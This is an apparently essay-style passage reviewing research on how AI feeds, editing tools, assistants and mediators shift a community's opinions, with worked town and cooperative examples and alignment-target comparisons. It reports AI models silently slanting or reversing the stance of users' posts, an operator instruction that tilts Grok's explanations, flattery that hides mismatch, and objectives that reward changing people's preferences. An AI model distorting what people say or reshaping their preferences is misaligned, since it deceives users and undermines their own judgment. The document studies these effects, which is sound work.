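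Length of exposure explains some of the disagreement between these experiments. The average YouTube participant watched for 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and Liu and colleagues stress that they can't rule out long-term effects. But length can't explain why seven weeks on X changed attitudes when three months on Facebook and Instagram did not.

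A better explanation is that the Facebook and Instagram experiment only removed the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched X's algorithm on began to follow conservative activists, so their chronological feeds came to contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts it had led them to. Removing the algorithm therefore left much of its influence in place, so an experiment that only removed it would find little change.

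This account fits the results well, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Participants had picked their original feed, and those who had picked the chronological one might have been easier to influence. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other measured traits, and the difference remained, but they accept that unmeasured traits such as personality could matter. Platforms also differ. On X, news outlets supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one, while the conservative share was 15% in the chronological feed and 17% in the algorithmic one. Another platform's algorithm might favour the other side or neither, and X can change its own at any time.

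The asymmetry also matters for how well people could protect themselves by clicking less. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) mathematically models users who click on fewer recommendations whenever their opinion has moved too far from where it started. This works in the model because its equations move people back toward their original opinion once they stop clicking. The X users who switched the algorithm off did not move back, at least while they stayed on the platform.

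The experiments also measured different attitudes. On X, neither switch changed which party people supported or how much they disliked the other. These attitudes are often decades old, whereas many people were still making up their minds about the investigations into Trump.

Ranking that targets hostile posts can change even how much people dislike the other party. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) used a language model to find posts in X feeds that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, then changed how prominently they appeared. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports a sample of 1,256 US users during the 2024 election campaign. Users felt less negative about the other party when they saw less of this material and more negative when they saw more. The shift was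 about as large as the change that usually occurs over three years in the US. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert warns against generalising from this figure because the study measured short-term effects in the most heated phase of the campaign.

### A different result without a change of mind

The YouTube experiments are reassuring about attitudes, but the recommendations did change what people watched. When a community has to choose between proposals, changing what people look at can be enough to change the choice.

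Suppose the town collects 40 ideas for the displaced parking and puts the five with the most votes on a ballot. One idea would appeal to 70% of residents, but it is low on the list and only 50 people read it, so it gets 35 votes. Another would appeal to only 40%, but 200 people read it, so it gets 80 votes. Only the second makes the ballot. The ranking did not change how anyone judged the ideas they read, and a survey before and after would find no change in attitudes. Even if the final vote is fair, residents cannot choose the first idea, which most of them would have liked.

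The reverse is also possible. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite a model by Lanzetti and colleagues in which recommendations influence every individual's opinion, yet the overall distribution of opinion can stay the same. For example, if a mediator leads ten residents to support closing the main street and ten others to oppose it, 20 people have changed their minds but the vote total is the same. An auditor would need to check both attitudes and results, since either check alone would miss one of the two kinds of influence.

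Individual residents may find it hard to notice when an AI mediator narrows the range of ideas their town considers. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues started with the real purchases of 2,191 Amazon customers, then simulated further purchases and periodically retrained shopping recommenders on them. Each simulated customer bought a wider range of products, but customers as a whole concentrated more of their purchases on a few popular ones. Real shoppers might behave differently, since the researchers had to assume how people choose when they ignore a recommendation. Still, the result shows how a resident could come across more ideas than before, and reasonably feel better informed, while the town as a whole considered fewer.

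### From songs and news to proposals

The evidence on attention probably applies best to tools that rank proposals, because the effect depends more on the length of the list than on the subject. Residents can read about three car parks in any order and still compare them all. Nobody was going to read all 3,940 ideas in Warren County, so the software's selection mattered far more there. Polis shows people statements to vote on instead of a chart to click through, which should weaken the influence of popularity.

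The evidence on attitudes is harder to apply. Feed experiments mostly ask about national politics, on which people have had years to form a view. A choice between car parks is more like a choice between unknown songs or unfamiliar candidates, so the small effects in the feed experiments may understate a mediator's influence on local questions. But a downloaded song affects only the person who chose it, while residents who will have to live with a decision for ten years may read further down the list and can hear their neighbours' objections before they vote. The flying club's choice of aircraft shows that order can matter even when people care about the result, although that was the order of votes, not the position of items on a screen.

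To test a mediator directly, researchers could randomly divide a community into several groups, start each with the same proposals in a different order, and let each group's votes update its own list. They could then compare the groups' winning proposals and attitudes. D'Ignazi and colleagues came close to this in a second experiment, which used news articles instead of proposals. The articles covered immigration, climate change, vaccination and gender policies. The researchers recruited 1,534 people and updated the rankings after each person had used them.

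The researchers compared two ranking rules and ran three separate copies of each list. Under the first rule, everyone shared one list, and articles rose according to how many people clicked on them. Under the second, left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning users each had their own list, and a like or share counted for 100 times as much as a click. The heavier weighting gave people with strong views more influence. In the researchers' earlier experiment, users at either extreme said they would like or share about half of the articles they opened, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

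| Average position out of ten (1 is the top) | Centrist articles | Strongly right-wing articles |
|---|---|---|
| One shared list, clicks only | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| Right-leaning users' own list, likes and shares rewarded | 5.5 | 3.2 |

Under the second rule, people on both the left and the right clicked on the most extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often. The experiment introduced separate lists and a reward for likes and shares at the same time, so it can't show which had the larger effect, though simulations suggest that separate lists did more to divide people. The results are less certain than the number of participants suggests, because there were only three copies of each list and the statistical tests treated every click as independent, even though people using the same list influenced what the next person saw. The experiment measured what people read, so it can't show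 whether anyone's opinion changed.

The experiment is still a useful warning for anyone designing a ranking of proposals. If the town's mediator counted every comment and share as extra support, the residents with the strongest feelings about the main street would have the most influence over what everyone else saw. One shared list with one click per person would limit their influence, and in the experiment such a list brought centrist articles to the top. But it would do little for the 30 residents who can't walk from the nearest bus stop. Few people share their problem, so a ranking by clicks could easily leave it near the bottom even though it isn't extreme.

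## How small influences add up across a community

Most experiments so far have measured the effect of one text, one session or a few weeks of use. In a community, a person whose opinion has shifted goes on to influence others, often through the same AI. A slant of two points in every message might fade as people argue back, or grow as they repeat it to one another. Nobody has followed a real community long enough to find out, but two mathematical models from 2026 show what could happen. In one, an AI edits what people write to each other, and the community drifts toward the AI's slant. In the other, each person has an AI assistant that reinforces what they used to want, and the community doesn't keep up as the world changes.

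### Slant in AI-edited posts

Suppose the town's online forum adds a button that improves a resident's comment before posting it. LinkedIn offered a similar button for more than two years. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested whether such edits change the opinion a text expresses.

The researchers asked nine language models to turn arguments into posts and to improve existing posts on 13 contested topics, such as abortion, gun control and school uniforms. They told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning. They then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) using five classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories. Together, the classifiers matched human labels on 87% of the posts and 90% of the arguments. The slant of an edit is the AI version's score minus the original's.

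When Google's Gemma 3 12B improved posts, it introduced a statistically significant slant on all six topics in that test. It made posts more favourable to abortion, feminism, Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and the acknowledgement of climate change, and less favourable to atheism. The other models had broadly similar slants, though the effect was not significant on a few topics. Since posts became more favourable to both Clinton and Trump, the slant is probably not just political. Part of it may come from making everything sound more enthusiastic.

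These averages leave out posts that changed sides altogether, because the researchers assumed that people wouldn't publish them. Such reversals were common on some topics, and usually ran in one direction:

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against to in favour | Gemma 3 12B: in favour to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 61% | 0.4% | 19% | 0.9% |
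| Acknowledging climate change | 57% | 6% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 17% | 2% | 6% | 0.9% |
| Atheism | 1% | 19% | 4% | 2% |

In one case, Llama 3.1 8B turned a post with the hashtag #AbortionIsMurder into one with #ProChoice. Some of the other reversals may be classifier errors, since the classifiers were right about only 82% of posts on feminism and might score a cheerful tone as support. But the scores respond to real differences in the text. When the researchers told Gemma to support conservative views, its slant on abortion weakened and then reversed.

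Asking an AI for its opinion is a poor way to predict how it will edit posts. Across models and topics, the correlation between stated opinions and edits was only moderate, at 0.41. The models expressed favourable opinions of atheism when asked directly but tended to edit posts against it.

A slant matters only if people publish the edited text and readers take it seriously. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* tested this on people, which Tsirtsis and colleagues did not. Participants preferred the AI's version to their own paragraph 63% of the time. Readers judged the writers' opinions to be 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when AI had helped. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce this effect. The AI-assisted paragraphs also moved readers' own opinions by 1.4 points more than the unassisted ones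 did. That difference disappeared when the AI had changed little about how the writer came across, and doubled when it had changed a lot.

### How a two-point slant becomes six

To estimate what such edits do to a whole community, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a model of opinion that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In each round, people form a new opinion from two ingredients, the opinion they started with and the opinions they read from others:

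new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion read from others

Here λ is stubbornness. At 1, people never move, and at 0 they simply adopt the average of what they read. In the original model, people read others' true opinions. In the new one, an AI edits each opinion x first:

edited opinion = m × x + (1 − m) × ν

The AI moves every opinion part of the way toward its neutral point, ν. The closer the parameter m is to 1, the less the AI changes each opinion. The researchers compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who talks to everyone and never changes position.

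Suppose the town's average support for closing the main street is 40 on a scale of 0 to 100. Let stubbornness be 0.2, m be 0.9 and the AI's neutral point be 60. The AI's version of the average comment then expresses support of 42, two points above the town's actual average.

| Round | Average opinion | Average opinion people read | Slant of the edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0 | 42.0 | 2.0 |
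| 1 | 41.6 | 43.4 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 42.8 | 44.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 1.5 |
| Eventually | 45.7 | 47.1 | 1.4 |

Residents read comments that are slightly too favourable and become a little more favourable themselves. Their next comments reflect this shift, and the AI slants those as well. Opinion stops moving at 45.7, which is the weighted average of residents' starting opinion (40) and the opinion in the comments they read (47.1): 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 47.1 = 45.7. An auditor who compared drafts with edited comments would find that the slant had fallen from 2 points to 1.4, and might conclude that the tool was becoming more faithful.

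Tsirtsis and colleagues derived a general formula for the final shift in average opinion, as a multiple of the slant in the first round:

amplification = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

In the town this is 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.9, which turns 2 points into 5.7. The result is very sensitive to stubbornness. At λ = 0.1 the same slant would move the town by 9.5 points. At λ = 0.5 it would move the town by only 1.8 points, less than the original 2, so the community would dampen the slant. If the model is right, a mediator could shift opinion much more on the car parks than on the main street, where residents are more stubborn.

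The formula requires everyone to be equally stubborn and to have as much influence on others as others have on them. A town with a popular newspaper editor would break the second condition. The researchers therefore ran simulations on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users, with stubbornness varying from person to person. They replaced the straight-line formula for edits with the curve they had measured from Gemma's edits. When 60% of users passed their posts through the AI, average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the initial slant. The effect was strongest when opinion was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side.

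The figure of 8.9 is the highest from a range of settings. It is also a ratio, so it could describe a fairly small shift if the initial slant was tiny. The network was real, but the researchers had to make up the users' opinions and stubbornness. The simulations show that amplification doesn't depend on the formula's simplifying assumptions, but not how large it would be on Twitter.

The straight-line formula may also misrepresent how AI changes opinions. It pulls all opinions toward one point, making them more alike, whereas readers in the writing experiment judged AI-assisted opinions to be more extreme. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), which simulated discussions between AI agents, found that each language model distorted opinions in its own way. GPT models exaggerated both sides about equally, while a Llama model shifted all opinions downward.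 Equal exaggeration would barely change the average opinion in an evenly divided town, but it could push a town that already leaned one way further in that direction. In those simulations, too, stubbornness absorbed much of the distortion.

### One line of instructions on X

The slant in these tests came from the models' training, and nobody seems to have chosen it. An operator can also introduce a slant through the instructions it gives the AI. Tsirtsis and colleagues looked for this in "Explain this post", a feature of the social network X that uses the AI model Grok to add context to other people's posts.

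X has published the instructions for this feature. The researchers gave Grok these instructions along with 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Grok produced three claims per post in each of five runs, for a total of 1,170. Another AI model then classified each claim. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the position and 4% opposed it. The researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, give or take about 15 points.

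The instructions contain four guidelines on what makes a good response. The researchers removed each in turn to find out which caused the difference. One tells Grok to "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective". ("Based" is slang for being unafraid to hold unpopular views.) Including that line raised the difference by about 20 points. Without it, the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

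The audit covered one topic, used posts from 2016, and did not measure whether the explanations changed readers' minds. But it shows that a single sentence that asks for objectivity and never mentions abortion can tilt what every user of a feature reads about the topic.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported complaints after an earlier change, in which the company behind Grok told it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. According to The Decoder, tests by the New York Times found that updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions by July 2025, but that it still leaned left on abortion. The Times and the audit may have found different results on abortion because they tested different versions of Grok, or because the Times asked for answers while the audit asked for explanations of posts. If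 the second reason is right, a mediator's answers would be a poor guide to how it explains what other people write.

### Assistants that hold people to their past

An AI with no slant of its own can still influence a community by reflecting people's old opinions back at them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant learns its user's values from past behaviour and acts on them, which reinforces those values in the user.

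The model also assumes that some set of values would serve each person best under current conditions, and that it changes as conditions do. For example, as summers get hotter, it might become best for the town to close its main street to cars for more hours a day. People gradually learn this from experience, while their assistants pull them back toward what they used to think:

change in the person = α × (assistant's estimate − person) + w × (best position − person)

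change in the assistant's estimate = λ × (person − assistant's estimate)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's influence, w is how fast people learn from experience, and λ is how fast the assistant learns about its user. (This λ has nothing to do with the stubbornness in the other model.)

If the best position moves at a steady speed v, the person and the assistant's estimate eventually move at that speed too, each trailing some way behind. The second equation then becomes v = λ × gap, so the gap between the person and the assistant's estimate is v/λ. The first becomes v = −α × v/λ + w × lag, where the lag is the person's distance behind the best position. Solving for the lag gives

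lag = (α + λ)v / (λw)

In their default settings, Tomašev and colleagues use v = 0.002 per step, w = 0.05 and 0.1 for both α and λ. The table adds a case with no AI influence and one with strong influence:

| | No influence (α = 0) | Default (α = 0.1) | Strong influence (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's lag behind the best position | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Gap between person and assistant's estimate | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

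At the default settings, the assistant doubles the person's lag, but the gap between the assistant and the person stays at 0.02 however strong the influence is. A developer who measured how well assistants match their users would get the same score in all three columns. This score doesn't measure the harm, because the assistant slows the person it is compared with.

Users wouldn't notice either. In the model, people use an assistant less when it matches them poorly, but at a gap of 0.02 they would still use it 99.8% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, in which the person and the assistant agree with each other while both fall behind. They add that flattery would make the trap harder to escape by hiding any mismatch that arises.

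The lag grows further if people also learn about the world through the assistant. If half of what they know about current conditions is filtered through its picture of their old values, the lag at the default settings rises from 0.08 to 0.18, while the gap stays at 0.02. A town's mediator is in a similar position when it summarises both residents' opinions and the evidence they are supposed to base them on.

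Faster learning removes most of the extra lag. An assistant that learned about its user five times as fast would reduce the lag from 0.08 to 0.048, close to the 0.04 without AI influence. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that very rapid updates might make a real system swing back and forth.

The researchers call the danger in their model value lock-in. In general, lock-in means that an AI's influence keeps a community at old preferences, or at preferences the AI induced, when it would otherwise have left them. In this model, the influence delays the change. If the best position suddenly jumped to a new place and stayed there, then by the equations above people would cover 90% of the distance in 46 steps without AI influence, 98 steps at the default settings and 287 steps with strong influence. In one of the researchers' simulations, a population under strong influence appeared stuck after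 such a jump, but the simulation ended 120 steps later. By the same equations, about a third of the distance would still have remained then, so the population may only have been moving slowly.

A long delay can still do lasting damage if a community has to make decisions before it ends. A town that takes twice as long to change its mind about flood risk might build on the flood plain in the meantime.

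The delay can also spread to institutions. In an extension of the model, the best position depends partly on what people currently want, much as a town's bus service depends on how many residents have asked for buses. The population then slows the conditions it is trying to keep up with. If that link is as strong as people's learning, conditions change at half their natural speed without AI influence and at a third with the default assistants. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

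### How neighbourhoods lose their differences

The north side of the town might have no bus service and need the main street open, while the south side would be better off if it closed. Tomašev and colleagues work through a case like this, with two groups whose best positions are +1 and −1. People learn from their own experience but also move toward the people they talk to.

Personal assistants do not affect the final result. If conditions stay constant, each assistant eventually matches its user's preferences exactly and stops influencing them. The groups lose their differences only because their members influence each other.

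This changes if the assistants share something. Developers often train AI systems to follow a written set of principles, sometimes called a constitution, which is the same for every user. In another extension of the model, these principles pull every assistant's estimate toward one fixed point, and the assistants pull their users in turn. If that point lies midway between the groups, each group ends up at

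w / (w + c + 2s)

on its own side, where c is the strength of the pull from the shared principles and s is the strength of social influence. With w = 0.05, and 0.05 for whichever of the other two is present, the results are:

| Influences besides people's own experience | North side | South side |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | −1 |
| Shared principles | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Social influence | +0.33 | −0.33 |
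| Both | +0.25 | −0.25 |

The town's average is zero in every row, so it does not show the change. The change matters because each side ends up wanting something that suits it less well. With both influences, north-side residents still lean toward keeping the street open, but only a quarter as strongly as their circumstances warrant.

Shared principles affect the town in the same way as the invisible neighbour in the first model. A municipal mediator is probably more like shared principles than like a set of personal assistants, because the whole town reads the same summary. It might therefore make neighbourhoods' preferences more alike even if their residents never spoke to one another. Some of that could be welcome, because people who share a street need to compromise. But the 30 residents who can't walk from the nearest bus stop would gain nothing from caring less about that problem.

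### What each model takes for granted

In the editing model, a community moves toward the AI's neutral point even if nothing in the world has changed. The AI in the assistant model has no position of its own and does harm by resisting change. The two problems also need different fixes. An assistant that learns faster holds its user back less, but more recent information about users wouldn't remove the editing tool's slant, because the slant doesn't come from old data.

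Neither model covers a mediator that has a slant and also learns from the opinions it has shifted. Tsirtsis and colleagues point to work by Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner that adds such retraining to the Friedkin–Johnsen model. The earlier example, in which a group drifted from mild opposition to mild support, shows why the combination matters. In the editing model, a fixed neutral point limits how far opinion can move, but there is no such limit when the mediator applies its slant afresh to each year's opinions.

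The editing model's most doubtful assumption is that people's stubbornness is fixed. Experiments with human groups support the basic Friedkin–Johnsen model, but people may become more stubborn when they lose a vote, or less stubborn when they see how isolated they are. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) proposes a version of the model for groups that vote repeatedly, in which members' stubbornness depends on how close they are to the result. Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated people who became less stubborn as others moved away from them, and who used the AI less as their own opinions became more extreme. Both behaviors affected how far opinion shifted, though not always in the expected direction. Opinion moved further toward the AI's slant when people with strong opinions were quicker to stop using the AI.

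Both models probably understate how long influence lasts. In the editing model, residents are always pulled toward their starting opinions, so if the town removed the AI, average support would fall from 45.7 back to 40. In the assistant model, the extra lag would also disappear. But X users who switched off the feed algorithm kept following the accounts it had led them to, and their attitudes did not move back. A town could similarly keep the habits, groups and plans that formed while it used the mediator.

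The assistant model depends on the idea that current conditions determine a best set of values. This works fairly well for flood defences, where events will show whether residents have adapted, but much less well for the value of a quiet street, since no measurement can show that residents have fallen behind. Tomašev and colleagues accept that some changes are harmful. If a society were drifting toward abandoning human rights protections, an AI that held people to their earlier values might protect them. The equations show that assistants slow changes in people's values, but whether this is harmful depends on what the changes are.

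Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, replaced personal assistants with one shared AI. In their model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own observations and from the AI's view. The AI's view comes partly from them, but they treat it as independent evidence, and the AI treats their updated opinions as new evidence in turn. Everyone therefore counts the same observations again and again. Above a threshold, the population becomes permanently confident in a wrong answer, which is a stronger form of lock-in than a delay. The threshold is

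number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI = 1

A trust of 1 means taking another's stated confidence at face value. In a town of 1,000, trust of just over 0.03 on each side would be enough. But this result depends on people not realising where the AI's view comes from, and residents who read a summary of their own comments know that it isn't independent evidence. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows.

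### Evidence from real use

The same researchers looked for signs of this loop in about 838,000 real conversations between 167,000 people and ChatGPT models. They measured how varied the topics in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, variety began to fall faster after each of the three model updates they could study. But over the whole year, it fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

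Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new model might attract different users or be useful for different tasks. The variety of topics in people's messages is also an indirect measure of their beliefs, since someone can ask an AI about fewer subjects without changing their mind about any of them.

Platforms already hold data that could test parts of the editing model. A company with a writing tool has both the drafts and the versions people published, so it could measure the slant that remains after users' edits. Public posts offer less evidence. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) used 169,137 posts to study how people use Grok in conversations on X. Such posts can show when people turn to an AI, but not what they privately thought before and after.

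Measuring amplification would require an experiment on whole communities, because a comparison group in the same town would also read the edited comments. Researchers would need to give the editing tool to some towns and not others, follow opinion over many rounds of discussion, and then withdraw the tool. If the editing model is right, opinion would move by more than the slant of a single comment and return to where it started once the tool was gone.

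To test for anchoring, researchers could instead randomly vary how strongly people's assistants rely on past preferences, then wait for a change that gives everyone a reason to reconsider, such as a new bus line. The assistant model predicts that people whose assistants relied heavily on the past would take longer to change their minds about driving. Researchers would need to compare them with people whose assistants relied less on the past, because comparing each person with their own assistant wouldn't reveal the delay.

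## Which version of the community's preferences should count

Researchers could learn from all these experiments exactly how a mediator changes a community's preferences and still not know whether it is aligned with the community. To judge that, someone must first decide which preferences count: the ones people had before they used the mediator, the ones they have now, or the ones they will have later.

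Take a food cooperative, a shop that its members own and run together. Each month an AI mediator summarises members' comments before they vote on what to do next. It can report plainly (N), which the cooperative treats as the mediator doing nothing. Or it can frame everything as growth (F), so that a complaint about long queues becomes a sign that the shop needs a second branch. Neither report contains anything false. Members start out caring most about low prices and knowing one another. A month of growth framing makes them growth-minded, and a month of plain reports returns them to their original outlook. They rate each month out of ten:

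| | Plain report (N) | Growth framing (F) |
|---|---|---|
| Members with their original outlook | 6 | 2 |
| Growth-minded members | 3 | 9 |

If the mediator always reports plainly, members rate every month 6. If it always frames its reports, they rate the first month 2, because their preferences haven't changed yet, and every later month 9. Framing therefore gets a lower total rating than plain reporting over two months (11 against 12) but a higher one over three (20 against 18).

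Those totals use whatever preferences members hold at the time. By members' original preferences, three months of framing are worth only 6 points, compared with 18 for plain reports. By growth-minded preferences, framing is worth 27 points and plain reports are worth 9. The growth-minded members really are happier, so whether the mediator served or manipulated them depends on whose ratings count.

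### The argument that alignment is undefined

Cases like this suggest that "aligned with the community" has no definite meaning. The argument has four premises:

1. A mediator can only be aligned with some target, such as the community's preferences.
2. What the mediator does affects which preferences the community comes to hold.
3. Those preferences disagree about what the mediator should do.
4. Nothing neutral selects one set of preferences over the others.

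The problem resembles the earlier one about voting methods, where "what the town wants" had no definite meaning until someone specified a procedure. The difference is that the mediator helps shape the rankings, whereas the nine residents' rankings stayed the same whichever voting method the town used.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives a recent version of the argument. Drawing on performative prediction, he calls the second premise "performative target shift", meaning that an AI system may influence the preferences and values by which people later evaluate it. He separates this from the problems of deciding what the target should be and finding out what people want. The cooperative doesn't have the last problem, because it knows every rating, but it still can't say which report is aligned.

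Members' contentment in three years would not reliably show that the mediator was aligned. Großmann argues that a standard based on results is almost impossible to test, because people can call any bad result "unintended" after the fact. He prefers the approach of negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time. In the cooperative, waiting would also favour growth framing, because the framing changes the members who will later judge it.

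The cooperative therefore needs to choose its target in advance. Großmann accepts that AI systems can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and a mediator could be aligned with "count every comment once". Großmann's argument applies to broader targets such as "give members what they want".

### Standards for the job

The most serious challenge to the first premise is that a mediator doesn't need to aim at the community's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. A cooperative already judges its treasurer this way, by whether the accounts are honest, whatever members think of the totals. A mediator's standards might require it to represent every view and add no slant.

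*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) also says there is no reason to search for one true collective objective. It says that whatever a society decides about a shared AI system, some people will prefer a different decision, and the society has to keep those people engaged. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) suggests that it may be prudent to align AI with a community's moral beliefs, partly because this would limit alignment with malicious goals.

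These proposals weaken the argument considerably. Members can agree on what makes a good mediator without agreeing about a second branch, and their views on mediators probably change more slowly. But someone still has to interpret the standards. "Add no slant" seems to forbid growth framing, yet growth-minded members could argue that plain reports are slanted because they play down the shop's best opportunity. If the mediator's framing persuaded them of this, it has influenced how they interpret the standard as well as what they prefer. Role standards therefore greatly reduce the mediator's influence over its target but don't eliminate it.

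### When influence creates a conflict

The second premise fails if the mediator has no effect, and some apparent changes in preference are unrelated to AI. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants completed three to five sessions within about two weeks and saw six of the choices repeatedly. They changed their answer to the same choice around 6–20% of the time, more often when it involved difficult trade-offs. A cooperative that retrained its mediator after each vote could easily mistake such instability for a new preference.

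But random switching can't explain a consistent shift in one direction, and earlier sections described several such shifts that experiments traced to AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) extends the premise to humanity as a whole. It argues that humanity's goals emerge as billions of people debate, persuade and imitate one another, without any institution choosing them, and that AI increasingly filters which ideas reach people. It cites Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, which is good evidence that a feed can change opinions about current events but much weaker evidence about humanity's highest goals.

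Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, made the second and third premises precise. They started from a Markov decision process, a standard model of an AI system acting over time, in which a fixed reward function scores each action. They then let the reward function change:

(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁) ~ T( · | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

Here s is the state of the world, a is the AI's action, and θ is the person's "cognitive state", meaning whatever affects how they score things, including beliefs and emotions. Kanwal and Tran's later equation has the same form but gives beliefs a separate variable. In the cooperative, θ is either the original outlook or the growth-minded one, and a is either N or F.

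A policy is a rule that tells the AI what to do in every situation. Carroll and colleagues count a policy as influencing people if it changes how their reward functions are likely to develop, compared with inaction. A target creates an incentive for influence if every policy that scores best on it influences people. These definitions include side effects, so growth framing would count even if the developer had only wanted livelier summaries.

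A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to all the preferences people could come to hold. The cooperative is a clear example, since permanent plain reporting is best under the original outlook and permanent framing is best under the growth-minded one.

Influence doesn't always create this kind of conflict. Suppose the mediator could write a third kind of report that members would rate 7 with their original outlook and 10 with a growth-minded one. That report would be the best by either standard, so the third premise would be false. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that people with very different worldviews agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, and that much apparent moral disagreement is really about facts. For example, two members might disagree about a second branch only because they expect different rents.

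Forethought nevertheless expects only limited convergence, because such goods are useful for many different purposes. Everyone in the cooperative can want it to have more money and still disagree about how to spend it. So the third premise has to be checked for each decision. It is probably false for many practical questions, where members want the same thing and need information, and true when the framing changes what they count as success.

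### Eight possible targets

The fourth premise is that no choice is neutral, which makes it the hardest to assess. The best test is to check each plausible candidate. Carroll and colleagues compared eight, and the table applies each to the cooperative, starting from members' original outlook.

| Target | Which preferences count | Choice in the cooperative | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those people hold at each moment | F over three months or more | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
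| Final | Those people hold at the end | F | Ignores everything people wanted earlier |
| Initial | Those people hold at the start | N | Can lock people in, or push them into a life they come to hate |
| Natural shifts | Those people would hold at each moment without the AI | N | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | Current ones, but the AI may not alter how they develop | N | Often permits little except inaction |
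| Myopic | Current ones, looking only one step ahead | N | Misses later harm, and can still reward influence |
| Privileged | One set that someone has picked as correct | N or F, depending on the pick | Someone has to pick |
| Unanimous | All possible ones, which must each rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | N | Often permits only inaction |

Developers already use rough versions of several of these, often without describing them as choices about whose preferences count. A recommender system that maximises clicks over a long period resembles the real-time target. Training language models on human ratings usually resembles the final target, because raters judge a response after reading it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may explain why such training can reward flattery and hiding information. The developer in the first section, who trained a mediator on votes that residents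 cast after reading its summary, also chose something close to the final target.

People often learn from experience and judge better afterwards, which makes the final target attractive, but later preferences aren't always wiser. In the kidney experiment, some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell from the choices alone whether these people had worked out what mattered or were just tired. In the cooperative, framing scores higher under the final target even if the mediator runs for a single month, because members end up rating that month 9 with framing and 6 with a plain report.

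Using initial preferences prevents the mediator from scoring better by changing people's minds, but it can cause lock-in. If a previous manager had already made members growth-minded when the mediator arrived, the mediator would use growth framing permanently. If members then began to return to their original outlook, it would push them back.

The initial target can also move people away from their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate it if he became one. An AI that served his initial preferences would encourage him to write poetry and to continue however miserable he became. The natural-shifts target would do the same, because without the AI he would have kept his ambition.

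Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that any fixed set of values becomes inadequate once it stops updating from the process it governs, partly because AI changes what the values mean. For example, people might consent to things only because they have grown attached to an assistant, a situation that the rule "respect consent" was not written to handle. Updating the mediator's target captures changes in preference that members have good reasons for, which a fixed target would miss, but it also captures changes that the mediator caused. Updating therefore solves the problem only if someone can distinguish these two kinds of change.

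The natural-shifts target uses the preferences people would have had without the AI, but those depend on what would replace it. Suppose the alternative to the mediator is a manager whose reports would make everyone growth-minded after a month. The target would then use the original ratings for the first month and the growth-minded ratings after that, so the best policy would be one plain report followed by permanent growth framing. Carroll and colleagues note that studies of social media have used chronological feeds, random recommendations and no platform at all as the neutral comparison. Choosing among these is a separate problem from estimating their effects, and the choice can determine which policy ranks best.

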